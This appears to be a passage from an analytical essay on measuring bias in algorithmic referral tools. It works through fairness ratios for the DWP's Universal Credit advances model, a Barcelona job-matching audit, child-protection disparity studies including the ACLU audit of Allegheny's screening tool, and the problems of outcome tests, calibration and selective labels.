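| Group | Referral | Correct referral | Product |
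|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The DWP called a ratio statistically significant if its 95 percent confidence interval excluded 1, and "notable" if the estimate itself fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. Every ratio in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

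Large samples make small gaps significant, which is why the DWP added the test of size. The usual interval for a rate ratio *R* runs from *R* ÷ *k* to *R* × *k*, where *k* is *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √[(1 − *r*(A))/*x*(A) + (1 − *r*(B))/*x*(B)] and *x* is a group's number of referrals. With rates of 30 and 20 percent and 100 cases in each group, the interval around 1.5 runs from 0.92 to 2.46, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 cases in each group, it runs from 1.28 to 1.75, outside the four-fifths band. The DWP published its verdicts without the interval limits, group sizes or underlying rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the interval around 1.35 for claimants aged 45 to 54 extends into the band, or whether the interval around 1.22 for those aged 25 to 34 extends beyond it.

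The choice of comparator also affects which disparities count as notable. The 35-to-44 group has the lowest referral rate of any age group, so every other group looks over-referred beside it. If the DWP had compared everyone with claimants aged 25 to 34, the referral ratio for those aged 45 to 54 would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.19 and would no longer have been notable. Their hit-rate ratio would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.70 and become notable. The department warns that its comparator is only a reference point, not a standard to aim for.

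### Reading the two together

The DWP considers it a good sign when both ratios move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and is right about that group more often, it is presumably finding more fraud there. The ratios for claimants aged 16 to 34 meet this test, but those for claimants aged 45 and over do not, because the model referred them more often and was right less often. The department concluded that for these older claimants the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

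The test is weak when both ratios are below 1. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single people, which is inside the band, but the referrals were correct 0.24 times as often. The DWP classed this result as consistent and a good outcome, although the hit-rate ratio was almost the lowest in the assessment. People who reported an illness had the same relative chance of a refusal as couples, 0.20, but their relative chance of a referral was less than half that of couples. This comparison is rough because the comparator groups differ, but it suggests that the model sends many couples for checks that find nothing.

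Two groups can have equal hit rates and still bear unequal burdens. Employees refused about the same share of referred requests from non-UK and UK nationals, so mistaken referrals made up about the same share of each group's referrals. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so their scored requests were also a little over twice as likely to be checked and then approved. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio of mistaken referrals per scored request must be higher than 2.80, because the model referred them 2.80 times as often as the comparison group and a larger share of those referrals were mistaken.

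Equality watchdogs may first check whether a model uses a characteristic at all. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the DWP had satisfied it that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". A ratio of 2.27 is still possible, since other details of a claim may be more common among non-UK nationals.

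### The figure of 49.24

The model was 49 times as likely to refer a claimant aged 66 or over as one aged 35 to 44. The DWP advises caution with this figure because the sample is small. People aged 66 or over can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit, and they made up 0.1 percent of the data.

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scored around one million people in a year, which would put about 1,000 of them in this age group. If the model had referred 50 of those 1,000, chance alone would leave the true referral ratio anywhere between about 38 and 65, and the hit-rate ratio of 0.23 would rest on perhaps five refusals. The small sample makes the exact figure unreliable, but it is a poor reason to doubt that the model referred this group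 far more often, since every value in that range is far above 1.

The figure also gives upper limits on referral rates, which the DWP did not publish. No group's referral rate can exceed 100 percent, so the rate for claimants aged 35 to 44 was at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2 percent. The rate for those aged 55 to 65 was then at most 5.7 percent, and the difference between the two groups was at most 3.7 percentage points. The ratio of their non-referral rates is at least 0.96, well within the four-fifths band. Restating the measure as non-referral, without publicising the change, would therefore have removed the finding for people aged 55 to 65. The ratio of referral rates still matters when the rates are low, since the extra checks fall on people who have asked for an advance because they cannot pay their bills.

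Where a claimant had asked for more than one advance, the DWP's analysts picked one request at random, so that each person counted once. This keeps the significance tests valid but understates how many people the model ever referred, because someone with three requests, one of them marked high risk, has only a one-in-three chance of being counted as a referral. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the DWP's most senior official wrote that employees had rejected around 7,000 requests referred by the model in three years. That is some 2,300 a year, or about 0.23 percent of one million people scored. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) gives a rate of under 0.2 percent because it divides by the 1.4 million advances the DWP paid, a total that excludes the refused requests.

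### Characteristics nobody measured

UK equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age, but the DWP measured only age, which it could work out from dates of birth. For other characteristics, it relies on an optional equality questionnaire for Universal Credit claimants, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 percent have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". The department applied that threshold to the claimants the model had marked high risk, and too few of them had given such an answer.

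The DWP's 70 percent rule guards against a real problem, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. But the threshold is a convention and offers little protection in the worst case. If 70 of 100 referred claimants answer and 35 of them are women, the true number of women could be anything from 35 to 65. An agency could publish such a range instead of withholding the figures. Under the rule, a group drops out of the fairness analysis if too few of its members answer, and people who distrust an agency have the most reason not to answer.

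The assessment covers nationality, couple status and reported illness because the DWP had data on them, but the department warns that none is a proxy for a protected characteristic. A reported illness may not meet the legal definition of disability, for example. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* described disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in an earlier internal analysis, which campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law. The department had seen "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" in those results.

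### Keeping the model and retraining it

In July 2025 the DWP decided to keep using the model and to retrain it. It judged concerns about discrimination to be "minimal", on the grounds that a person makes every decision, that honest claimants whom the model refers wait a median of one extra day, and that fraud is found about three times as often among the model's referrals as in a random control sample. It promised to measure how retraining affects the age and nationality gaps.

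Retraining can reduce these referral disparities only partly by removing mistaken referrals. If the new version dropped only mistaken referrals of people aged 55 to 65 until their hit rate matched the comparator's, and nothing else changed, their referral ratio would fall from 2.80 to 1.62, the product of the original referral and hit-rate ratios. That would be a large improvement, but the ratio would still be outside the four-fifths band. For non-UK nationals, whose hit rate is already almost equal to the comparator's, the referral ratio would barely move. To bring these groups inside the band, the new model would have to miss some of the requests that employees now refuse, or find more in the comparator group. An agency that promises to reduce both "disparities" and "inconsistencies" may therefore be unable to do both.

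In December 2025 the government published a transparency record for the model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which still cited the July assessment. It states that the department retrains the model if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. On 3 September the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, published a letter dated 10 July about that assessment, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The July 2025 ratios of 2.80 and 2.27 describe the model before retraining, so the letter is the starting point for finding out how retraining affected them.

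In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates. It stated that the DWP does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to an employee for review before payment, and the department evidently does not count this review as an investigation. If a request for a disparity figure doesn't name the exact decision, the reply can be accurate without providing the figure.

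### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists in Barcelona

In job placement, people want referrals, so a ratio *below* 1 indicates a disadvantage. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered jobseekers with vacancies. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, runs them on the commercial platform TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the profiles it returns. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an August 2026 audit from the firm Eticas, examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

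Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing women's odds at the later stage by their odds at the earlier one converts two shares like these into a rate ratio: (49.8 ÷ 50.2) ÷ (51.5 ÷ 48.5) = 0.93. An audit of overall outcomes alone would have passed the system. The hiring figure is the least reliable in the data, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after they get the shortlist.

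The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell looked at shortlisting by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Minimum salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Minimum salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, the shortlisting rates were practically equal, with a ratio of 1.010. Women were thus least likely to reach the shortlist, relative to men, for the more secure and better-paid jobs. A count of hires also gives a part-time job the same weight as a full-time one. Even before shortlisting, the agency had matched women to vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less than men's. This gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so it did not arise only because women looked for work in worse-paid industries. A referral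 rate doesn't measure this disparity, because it counts the woman and the man as matched whatever their jobs pay.

A change in shares can understate a gap between groups. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of matched candidates and 14.6 percent of those shortlisted, a drop of 12.4 points. Converting these shares with the same formula gives a ratio of 0.46, which means a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 points from 70.7 percent, which gives a ratio of about 1.28, outside the four-fifths band in women's favour.

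These ratios do not show who or what caused the gaps. The data do not include qualifications, skills or work experience, the vendor does not disclose how TalentClue ranks profiles, and the agency does not record the search terms its analysts choose. Galdón-Clavell argues that the full-time gap cannot reflect candidates' preferences because analysts do the matching. That seems too strong, because a jobseeker's profile may well show what hours they can work.

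The audit also counts matches rather than people, which weakens some of its results. A jobseeker matched to 40 vacancies appears 40 times, and the significance tests treat those entries as independent. The DWP avoided this problem by counting each claimant once. The problem probably makes little difference for the large groups, but it may matter a great deal for non-binary candidates, whose shortlisting ratio of 0.295 rests on 285 entries, possibly from only a few dozen people, and about ten shortlistings. Galdón-Clavell calls that result indicative.

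The results by origin need the same caution. The agency shortlisted EU candidates from outside Spain 0.565 times as often as Spanish candidates, and forwarded them to employers 0.386 times as often. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.68, so once shortlisted, these candidates were about a third less likely to be forwarded than Spanish candidates. The equivalent ratio for candidates from outside the EU is 0.24. But the audit reports 242 candidates in that group and a forwarding rate of 0.077 percent, which would be about a fifth of one person. At least one of those two numbers must be wrong or refer to something else.

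People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force, but the data contain none of them. They may not have registered, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Their absence shows up only in a comparison with the population, not in any ratio between stages, because a group with nobody at the first stage has no rate to calculate at the next.

The gap also narrowed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022, though the audit found no record of retraining or of any deliberate attempt to close it. Over the same years the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. If rates halve and relative chances stay the same, the gap in points halves too. Assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's shortlisting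 rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have shrunk to about 3.2 points, so more than half of the narrowing came from the fall in the overall rate. The rest came from an improvement in women's relative chances, which the five-year ratios in the table above don't show because they average across years.

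## When is a difference in referral rates unjustified?

Ratios like these measure the size of a gap but don't show whether it is fair. A county that investigates Black families more often than white families may be responding to greater need, treating similar families differently, or both. An *unwarranted disparity* is a difference in referral rates between people of different groups who have the same need or risk. Nobody can observe need directly, so every estimate relies on a stand-in, and much of the disagreement about child protection concerns which stand-in to use.

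### Greater need or unequal treatment

Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, argue that the racial gaps mostly reflect need. They reason that if people reported Black families more than the danger to children warranted, the racial gap in reports should be wider than the gaps in hardships that child-protection agencies do not record. They compared national child-protection records with census and health statistics for 2005 to 2019. The report rate for Black children was less than twice the white rate. Black rates of child poverty, single-parent families, teenage births and adults without a high-school diploma were about two to three times the white rates. The gaps in infant mortality, very low birthweight and homicide were also wider than the gap in reports.

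In recent years, Black children were also no more likely than white children to be removed from home after a report. Their odds of removal were 0.78 times those of white children in 2017, down from 1.21 times in 2007, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of allegation, who made the report and the typical income of same-race households in the county. Drake and colleagues conclude that reducing reports about Black children depends on tackling conditions such as poverty and segregation. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a co-author, also helped develop the AFST.

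The argument assumes that the racial gap in maltreatment is about as wide as the gaps in poverty and infant deaths. If Black children suffered maltreatment at 1.5 times the white rate, a report rate 1.9 times as high would still mean over-reporting. The national figures also leave out Pennsylvania because of problems with its data. In Allegheny County in 2015, Black children were about four times as likely as white children to be investigated, roughly twice the national gap, so the national result is weak evidence about Pittsburgh.

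In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied how Michigan's child-protection staff handled the reports they received, but not who gets reported. They found that reports about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Call screeners and investigators made these decisions without a predictive model like the AFST, but the method would also work for algorithm-assisted decisions.

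### How the Michigan estimate works

As a proxy for need, the researchers begin with whether a child would face a new investigation within six months if left at home. This section calls such children "at risk".

The unwarranted disparity in screening is the average difference in referral rates between Black and white children with the same risk status. Among children who were not at risk, screeners referred Black children for investigation 5.2 percentage points more often than white children. Among children who were at risk, the difference was 3.8 points. About 14 percent of all reported children were at risk, so the weighted average is 5.2 × 0.86 + 3.8 × 0.14, or 5.0 points.

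Nobody can observe whether a child in foster care would have faced a new investigation at home. Suppose screeners receive 1,000 reports about one group, and we know that 130 of the children are at risk. They screen out 400 reports, and 50 of those children later face a new investigation. The screeners must then have referred the other 80 at-risk children, or 62 percent of them. Of the 870 children who were not at risk, they screened out 350 and referred 520, or 60 percent. The agency's records would supply every input to this calculation except the 130.

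Researchers can estimate that number when calls are assigned to screeners more or less by chance. Michigan's hotline sends each call to whichever screener has waited longest, so within a given day and shift, screeners get similar mixes of families. Some screeners' reports hardly ever lead to removal, because those screeners screen out many calls or because investigators leave nearly all the children at home, so later outcomes are known for almost all the children in those reports. Baron and colleagues plotted the rate of new investigations against the removal rate for 162 screeners and extended the line to a hypothetical screener whose reports never lead to removal. They estimated that 12.9 percent of reported Black children and 14.1 percent of white children were at risk.

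The same method works for investigators because local offices assign most cases by rotation. Across 814 investigators and about 245,000 investigations, the removal rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children with the same potential for maltreatment. The average removal rate was 3.4 percent. Across screening and investigation together, the gap in removals was 1.1 percentage points per report received, and screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of that gap.

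| Gap between Black and white children, in percentage points | Referral by screeners | Removal by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| After controlling for recorded characteristics | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Between children with the same potential for maltreatment | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Differences in need explain almost none of the raw gap in screening. Among investigated children, white children were more likely to be at risk, so accounting for need widens the gap in removals. An ordinary regression on recorded characteristics would have understated both gaps.

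The extended line has a limited effect on the results because so few children are removed. Baron and colleagues also calculated the gaps assuming that none of the removed children were at risk, and then that all were. Across every combination, the screening gap stayed between about 4.95 and 5.1 points and the removal gap between 1.2 and 2.1. A more serious concern is that contact with an investigator may change a child's risk even without a removal. But to erase the removal gap, that contact would have to lower the risk for Black children by around 5 points and raise it for white children by as much, which seems unlikely.

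The study's stand-in for need, a new investigation, is weaker because it requires someone to make another report. If callers over-report Black families, Black children look riskier than they are, and the true disparity is larger than the estimate. The study also leaves out repeat reports within a year, to keep the assignment of staff close to random. The families in those reports are often the ones a tool like the AFST has the most information about.

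A sound estimate of unwarranted disparity still does not show which group staff are treating wrongly. In Michigan the gap was concentrated among at-risk children, of whom 7.9 percent of the Black children and 3.9 percent of the white children were placed in foster care. Baron and colleagues took this to suggest that staff may leave too many white children in dangerous homes, since earlier Michigan research found that children whose removal was a close call did better in foster care. White investigators removed at-risk Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than at-risk white children, while Black investigators removed at-risk white children 5.7 points more often than at-risk Black children.

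Baron and colleagues also analyzed the national records that Drake and colleagues used, and estimated a removal gap of 0.3 to 1.7 points in the average state. So the two teams disagree more about what to hold constant than about the data. Both could be largely right, because people may report Black families roughly in line with hardship while staff still treat similar reports differently. An agency monitoring its own staff needs the Michigan kind of comparison, because staff do not control who gets reported.

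### What adjusting for the score hides

Few agencies can run a study like Michigan's. A cheaper check is to compare referral rates for people with the same model score, which shows whether staff treat them alike. This comparison hides any bias in the score itself, so the remaining gap can differ from the unwarranted disparity. Statisticians call this problem included-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where lenders refuse loans in certain neighbourhoods. An analyst who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminate by neighbourhood.

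The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, audited the AFST in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). In its data, 27 percent of households with a Black member included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of other households. Suppose, for illustration, that such a record indicates nothing about danger to a child but raises the score from 10 to 15. Suppose also that staff refer 70 percent of reports scoring 15 and 40 percent of those scoring 10, whatever the family's race. They would then refer 48.1 percent of reports about Black households and 42.7 percent of the others. The whole 5.4-point gap is unwarranted, even though staff refer both groups at the same rate at each score.

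Adjusting for a score can also produce a gap. Drake and colleagues describe an older single-state study that found no racial gap in substantiated cases after adjusting for income and similar characteristics. A gap appeared only when the researchers also adjusted for caseworkers' risk scores. If those scores were accurate, staff were harsher on Black families than on other families who posed the same risk. If the scores understated the risk in Black families, the adjustment may have created the gap.

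The same problem arises when a study includes only cases that passed an earlier stage, because the selection at that stage may already be biased. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) develops methods that account for this when designing a remedy. At a minimum, an agency can publish the gap in referral rates with and without adjustment for the score. The difference between the two figures is the part of the gap that the score accounts for, and the agency has to justify that part separately.

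### The outcome test

Another approach compares hit rates instead of referral rates. Gary Becker proposed this "outcome test" for lending. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard. In investigations, by contrast, a group with a lower hit rate has probably been referred on weaker grounds. The test is useful because the analyst does not need to know everything staff knew.

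The outcome test can give the wrong answer even when staff apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose staff refer anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. In group A, half the people have a risk of 10 percent and half a risk of 50 percent. In group B, half have a risk of 10 percent and half a risk of 30 percent. Staff refer the riskier half of each group, so the hit rates are 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B. The test would wrongly suggest that staff are biased against group B.

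Comparing hit rates can also miss bias. If staff referred everyone in group A but kept the 25 percent rule for group B, the hit rate for A would fall to 30 percent, the average of 10 and 50. The two groups' hit rates would match, even though staff applied no threshold to group A.

Both errors arise because a hit rate averages over everyone referred, including people far above the threshold. This problem is known as infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzes 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that it can make hit rates misleading in practice as well as in theory.

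A partial remedy is to use referral rates and hit rates together. Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that a group with both a higher referral rate and a lower hit rate must be facing a lower threshold, provided that one group's share of the people at each risk level keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. They found that this condition approximately held in data on lending, law-school admissions, bail and police stops. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

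The condition can fail when decision-makers can judge risk more easily in one group than in the other. This could plausibly happen in child protection, where public agencies hold more records on poor families than on families who pay for private services. The test also finds nothing in many cases. In the 25 percent example, it correctly finds nothing because staff refer half of each group.

As a rule of thumb, the DWP considers it a good sign when both ratios move in the same direction, which roughly approximates this test. Claimants aged 55 to 65 had a referral ratio of 2.80 and a hit-rate ratio of 0.58, so they appear to face a lower threshold. Since the model uses one cut-off for everyone, this suggests that its scores overstate their risk.

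The ratios for non-UK nationals, 2.27 for referrals and 0.97 for hit rates, are harder to interpret. By the outcome test, the model looks unbiased because the hit rates are almost equal. By the department's own rule, the ratios are a warning because the model referred non-UK nationals far more often without being right more often. Either reading could be correct. Suppose that 2 in 100 UK nationals and 4.5 in 100 non-UK nationals have a 50 percent chance of fraud, and everyone else has a 1 percent chance. Applying the same threshold to everyone would give a referral ratio of 2.25 and equal hit rates. But the example in which staff referred everyone in group A also gave equal hit rates, with a referral ratio of 2, and there staff plainly treated the groups unequally.

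To help judge whether the difference in referral rates is justified, the DWP could compare refusal rates among UK and non-UK nationals whose scores are just above the cut-off. If employees refuse a smaller share of the non-UK nationals' requests, the score overstates their risk relative to UK nationals. This comparison is only reliable if the employees' decisions are fair. If they refuse honest non-UK nationals more readily than honest UK nationals, the refusals will seem to confirm the model's risk scores.

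### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A score is *calibrated* across groups if children with the same score are equally likely to be in danger, whichever group they belong to. People also expect a fair tool to make each type of error at the same rate for every group. When base rates differ between groups, a tool generally cannot meet both expectations.

Suppose a tool gives only two scores, and 60 percent of children with a high score and 10 percent of children with a low score are in danger. The tool is calibrated, and staff refer every child with a high score. Each group has 100 children.

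| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in danger | 20 | 40 |
| High score | 20 (12 in danger, 8 safe) | 60 (36 in danger, 24 safe) |
| Low score | 80 (8 in danger, 72 safe) | 40 (4 in danger, 36 safe) |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Safe children referred | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Children in danger missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

A safe family in group B is four times as likely to face an investigation as a safe family in group A, and an endangered child in group A is four times as likely to be missed as one in group B. The tool treats the two groups the same way, but more of group B's children have the high score, and 40 percent of children with that score are safe.

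The general relationship is *f* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*] × (1 − *m*), where *p* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate, *f* the share of safe children referred and *m* the share of endangered children missed. If the tool has a hit rate of 60 percent and misses 25 percent of endangered children in both groups, *f* has to be 12.5 percent for group A and 33 percent for group B. When base rates differ, groups with the same hit rate and the same *m* can have the same *f* only if the tool never refers a safe child or finds no endangered children. Alexandra Chouldechova, who worked on the AFST, published this relationship in 2017 in a paper on scores that predict reoffending.

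With a finer scale of scores, the two error rates can match at one cut-off even if the score is calibrated, but the hit rates then differ. This happened in the earlier example of equally skilled staff, whose referrals were correct 31 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version for the whole scale in 2016. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in each group both for endangered children and for safe children.

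An agency therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants, and it should choose before it sees the results. Otherwise critics and the agency can always find a measure that supports their own side. The choice depends on who bears the burden. Equal calibration lets staff read a score the same way for every family, while equal error rates keep safe families in one group from facing a greater chance of investigation than safe families in another.

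### What the model is trained to predict

The conflict depends on base rates, which depend on the outcome the agency records. For the AFST that outcome is removal from home within two years, which is itself an official decision. In the Michigan data, investigators removed 13.4 percent of the at-risk Black children they investigated and 7.6 percent of the at-risk white children. A model trained on those removals, with inputs that distinguish the groups, would give at-risk Black children about 1.8 times the predicted probability of removal that it gives at-risk white children. It would still pass a calibration test, because children would be removed at the rates it predicted. Leaving race out of the inputs weakens the effect but does not eliminate it if other inputs, such as probation records, differ by race.

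Allegheny County defends the target on the grounds that a judge has to order each removal. Judges also order removals in Michigan, but Baron and colleagues report that judges and supervisors there rarely disagree with the investigator. If Pittsburgh's courts are similar, a judge's order is a weak independent check. Sarah Morris, a Denver attorney quoted in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, calls the result a feedback loop, in which the model predicts what a biased system will do.

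A well-known case of a misleading target comes from US health care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted the cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

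But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care, so the software scored them as healthier. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

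The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on the records of 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a prediction target that combined cost with measures of health, and it reduced the bias by 84 percent. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, asking the company either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

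The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with an outcome the model was not trained on. For a child-protection model, an agency could compare how often Black and white children with the same score receive hospital treatment for injuries, since child-protection staff do not decide who needs treatment. If Black children with a score of 18 were treated for injuries far less often than white children with the same score, the score would overstate the danger to Black children. However, injuries are a poor measure of neglect, which makes up most of what the AFST scores.

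### The ACLU audit of the AFST

The ACLU audit examined choices the AFST's developers made while building the tool. The auditors worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit, and obtained the model's weights and the county's records of reports from 2010 to 2014. They calculated the scores that the version in use in 2021 would have given those families, so most of the findings are about what the tool would have recommended. They counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone in the report as Black.

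Displaying only the highest score in a household greatly widened the racial disparity. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black children received each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, the tool would have put 33 percent of Black households under the high-risk default, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households. Larger families do not explain this gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households with the same number of children.

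The auditors then retrained the model without some of its most contested inputs. Removing juvenile probation records barely changed the model's overall accuracy (the area under the curve fell from 0.739 to 0.737). The removal also cut the share of families with such a record whom the tool labelled high risk by more than 10 percent. Removing every input that recorded whether someone had *ever* been in the county jail, on probation or eligible for certain public benefits also gave an area under the curve of 0.737. Those inputs can never improve for a family, and they are unevenly distributed. In 65 percent of Black households, someone had been in the county jail, compared with 40 percent of other households.

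Behavioural-health records raised a separate concern, because the conditions they cover can count as disabilities under US law. The auditors found that, among people whose other inputs were identical, scores were up to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had such a record.

The audit gives good evidence that the developers could have dropped these inputs with little loss of accuracy. However, the area under the curve summarises the ranking of all children, while the high-risk default depends only on the top of the scale, so a small overall loss could hide a larger one there. Among reports listing five or more children, the tool would have recommended that 47.4 percent of Black households be screened in, compared with 30 percent of other households. Removing the "ever" inputs narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The gap alone does not show an unwarranted disparity, because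 the auditors did not compare families with the same need.

The auditors asked Allegheny County for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023. Gerchick, Jegede and other members of the audit team wrote in a summary for general readers that they never received a response.

The county had defended some of the same choices that January, when Justice Department lawyers were examining whether the tool discriminated against disabled parents. It told reporters that the disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need more support. According to Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), the county added that it had removed some disability-related inputs in past updates and that staff could always override the tool. Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that she knew of no risk assessment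 in child welfare, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use.

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), which summarizes Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's study, reports that racial gaps narrowed after the tool was introduced. It does not discuss the audit, and its finding does not answer the auditors' objections, because gaps could narrow even if some inputs were unfair. The county's point about prediction only partly answers them. The inputs may well help to predict removal, but the auditors' retrained models predicted it almost as well without them. Neither result shows whether the inputs help to identify children in danger.

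## How can errors be counted among people who were never referred?

To know whether a tool finds the children in danger, a county would also have to know about the children its investigators never visited. Investigators record what they find in the homes staff send them to. A child whom staff wrongly screened out comes to the county's attention only if someone reports the family again or the child appears in another agency's records.

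Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The "label" is the true outcome, and analysts see it only, or mainly, for people selected by an earlier decision. In bail, for example, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in medical testing, lending, hiring, policing, financial auditing and child welfare.

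### What missing outcomes do to the figures

Suppose staff receive 1,000 reports about each of two groups, and 100 children in each group are in danger, but staff refer children in group A more readily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports referred | 400 | 200 |
| Children in danger found | 60 | 40 |
| Found per 100 referrals | 15 | 20 |
| Found per 100 reports | 6 | 4 |
| Children in danger missed (unknown to the agency) | 40 | 60 |

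Staff miss 60 percent of the endangered children in group B and 40 percent of those in group A, but the agency's records don't show this. In the rates the agency can calculate, danger looks more common in group B per referral and more common in group A per report, although it is equally common in both groups.

Either error can get into the next version of the model. If developers train it only on referred cases, it will tend to overrate the danger in group B. Lenders call training this way the "known good-bad" approach, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). If developers instead count every unreferred child as safe, the model will rate group A as 1.5 times as risky as group B, provided its inputs distinguish the groups. Staff who follow this second model will investigate more of group A's families and find more danger there, and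 the next round of data will seem to confirm the score.

The DWP's advances model is open to the same feedback, because its developers trained it on past outcomes of advance requests. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* adds that the training data included earlier fraud referrals. If the model never flags a type of fraud, that fraud will enter the data only when another check catches it. The DWP withholds the description of the training data from its transparency record, so outsiders cannot tell how it deals with this problem.

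Published miss rates have the same weakness. In Pittsburgh before the AFST, the false-negative rate, based on later entries to foster care, was twice as high for reports involving Black children as for those involving white children. Staff may have missed Black children in danger twice as often. But the rate would also be twice as high if staff missed both groups equally often and a missed Black child was twice as likely to come to the county's attention again. That is plausible, because people there report Black children much more often.

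Comparing groups only among referred people doesn't solve this problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equality between groups among the people selected does not guarantee equality in the whole population. For example, one common fairness measure compares groups by the share of people in need whom staff refer. Among referred people, that share is 100 percent in every group, so the gap is zero no matter how many people in need staff missed.

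### Reviewing a random sample

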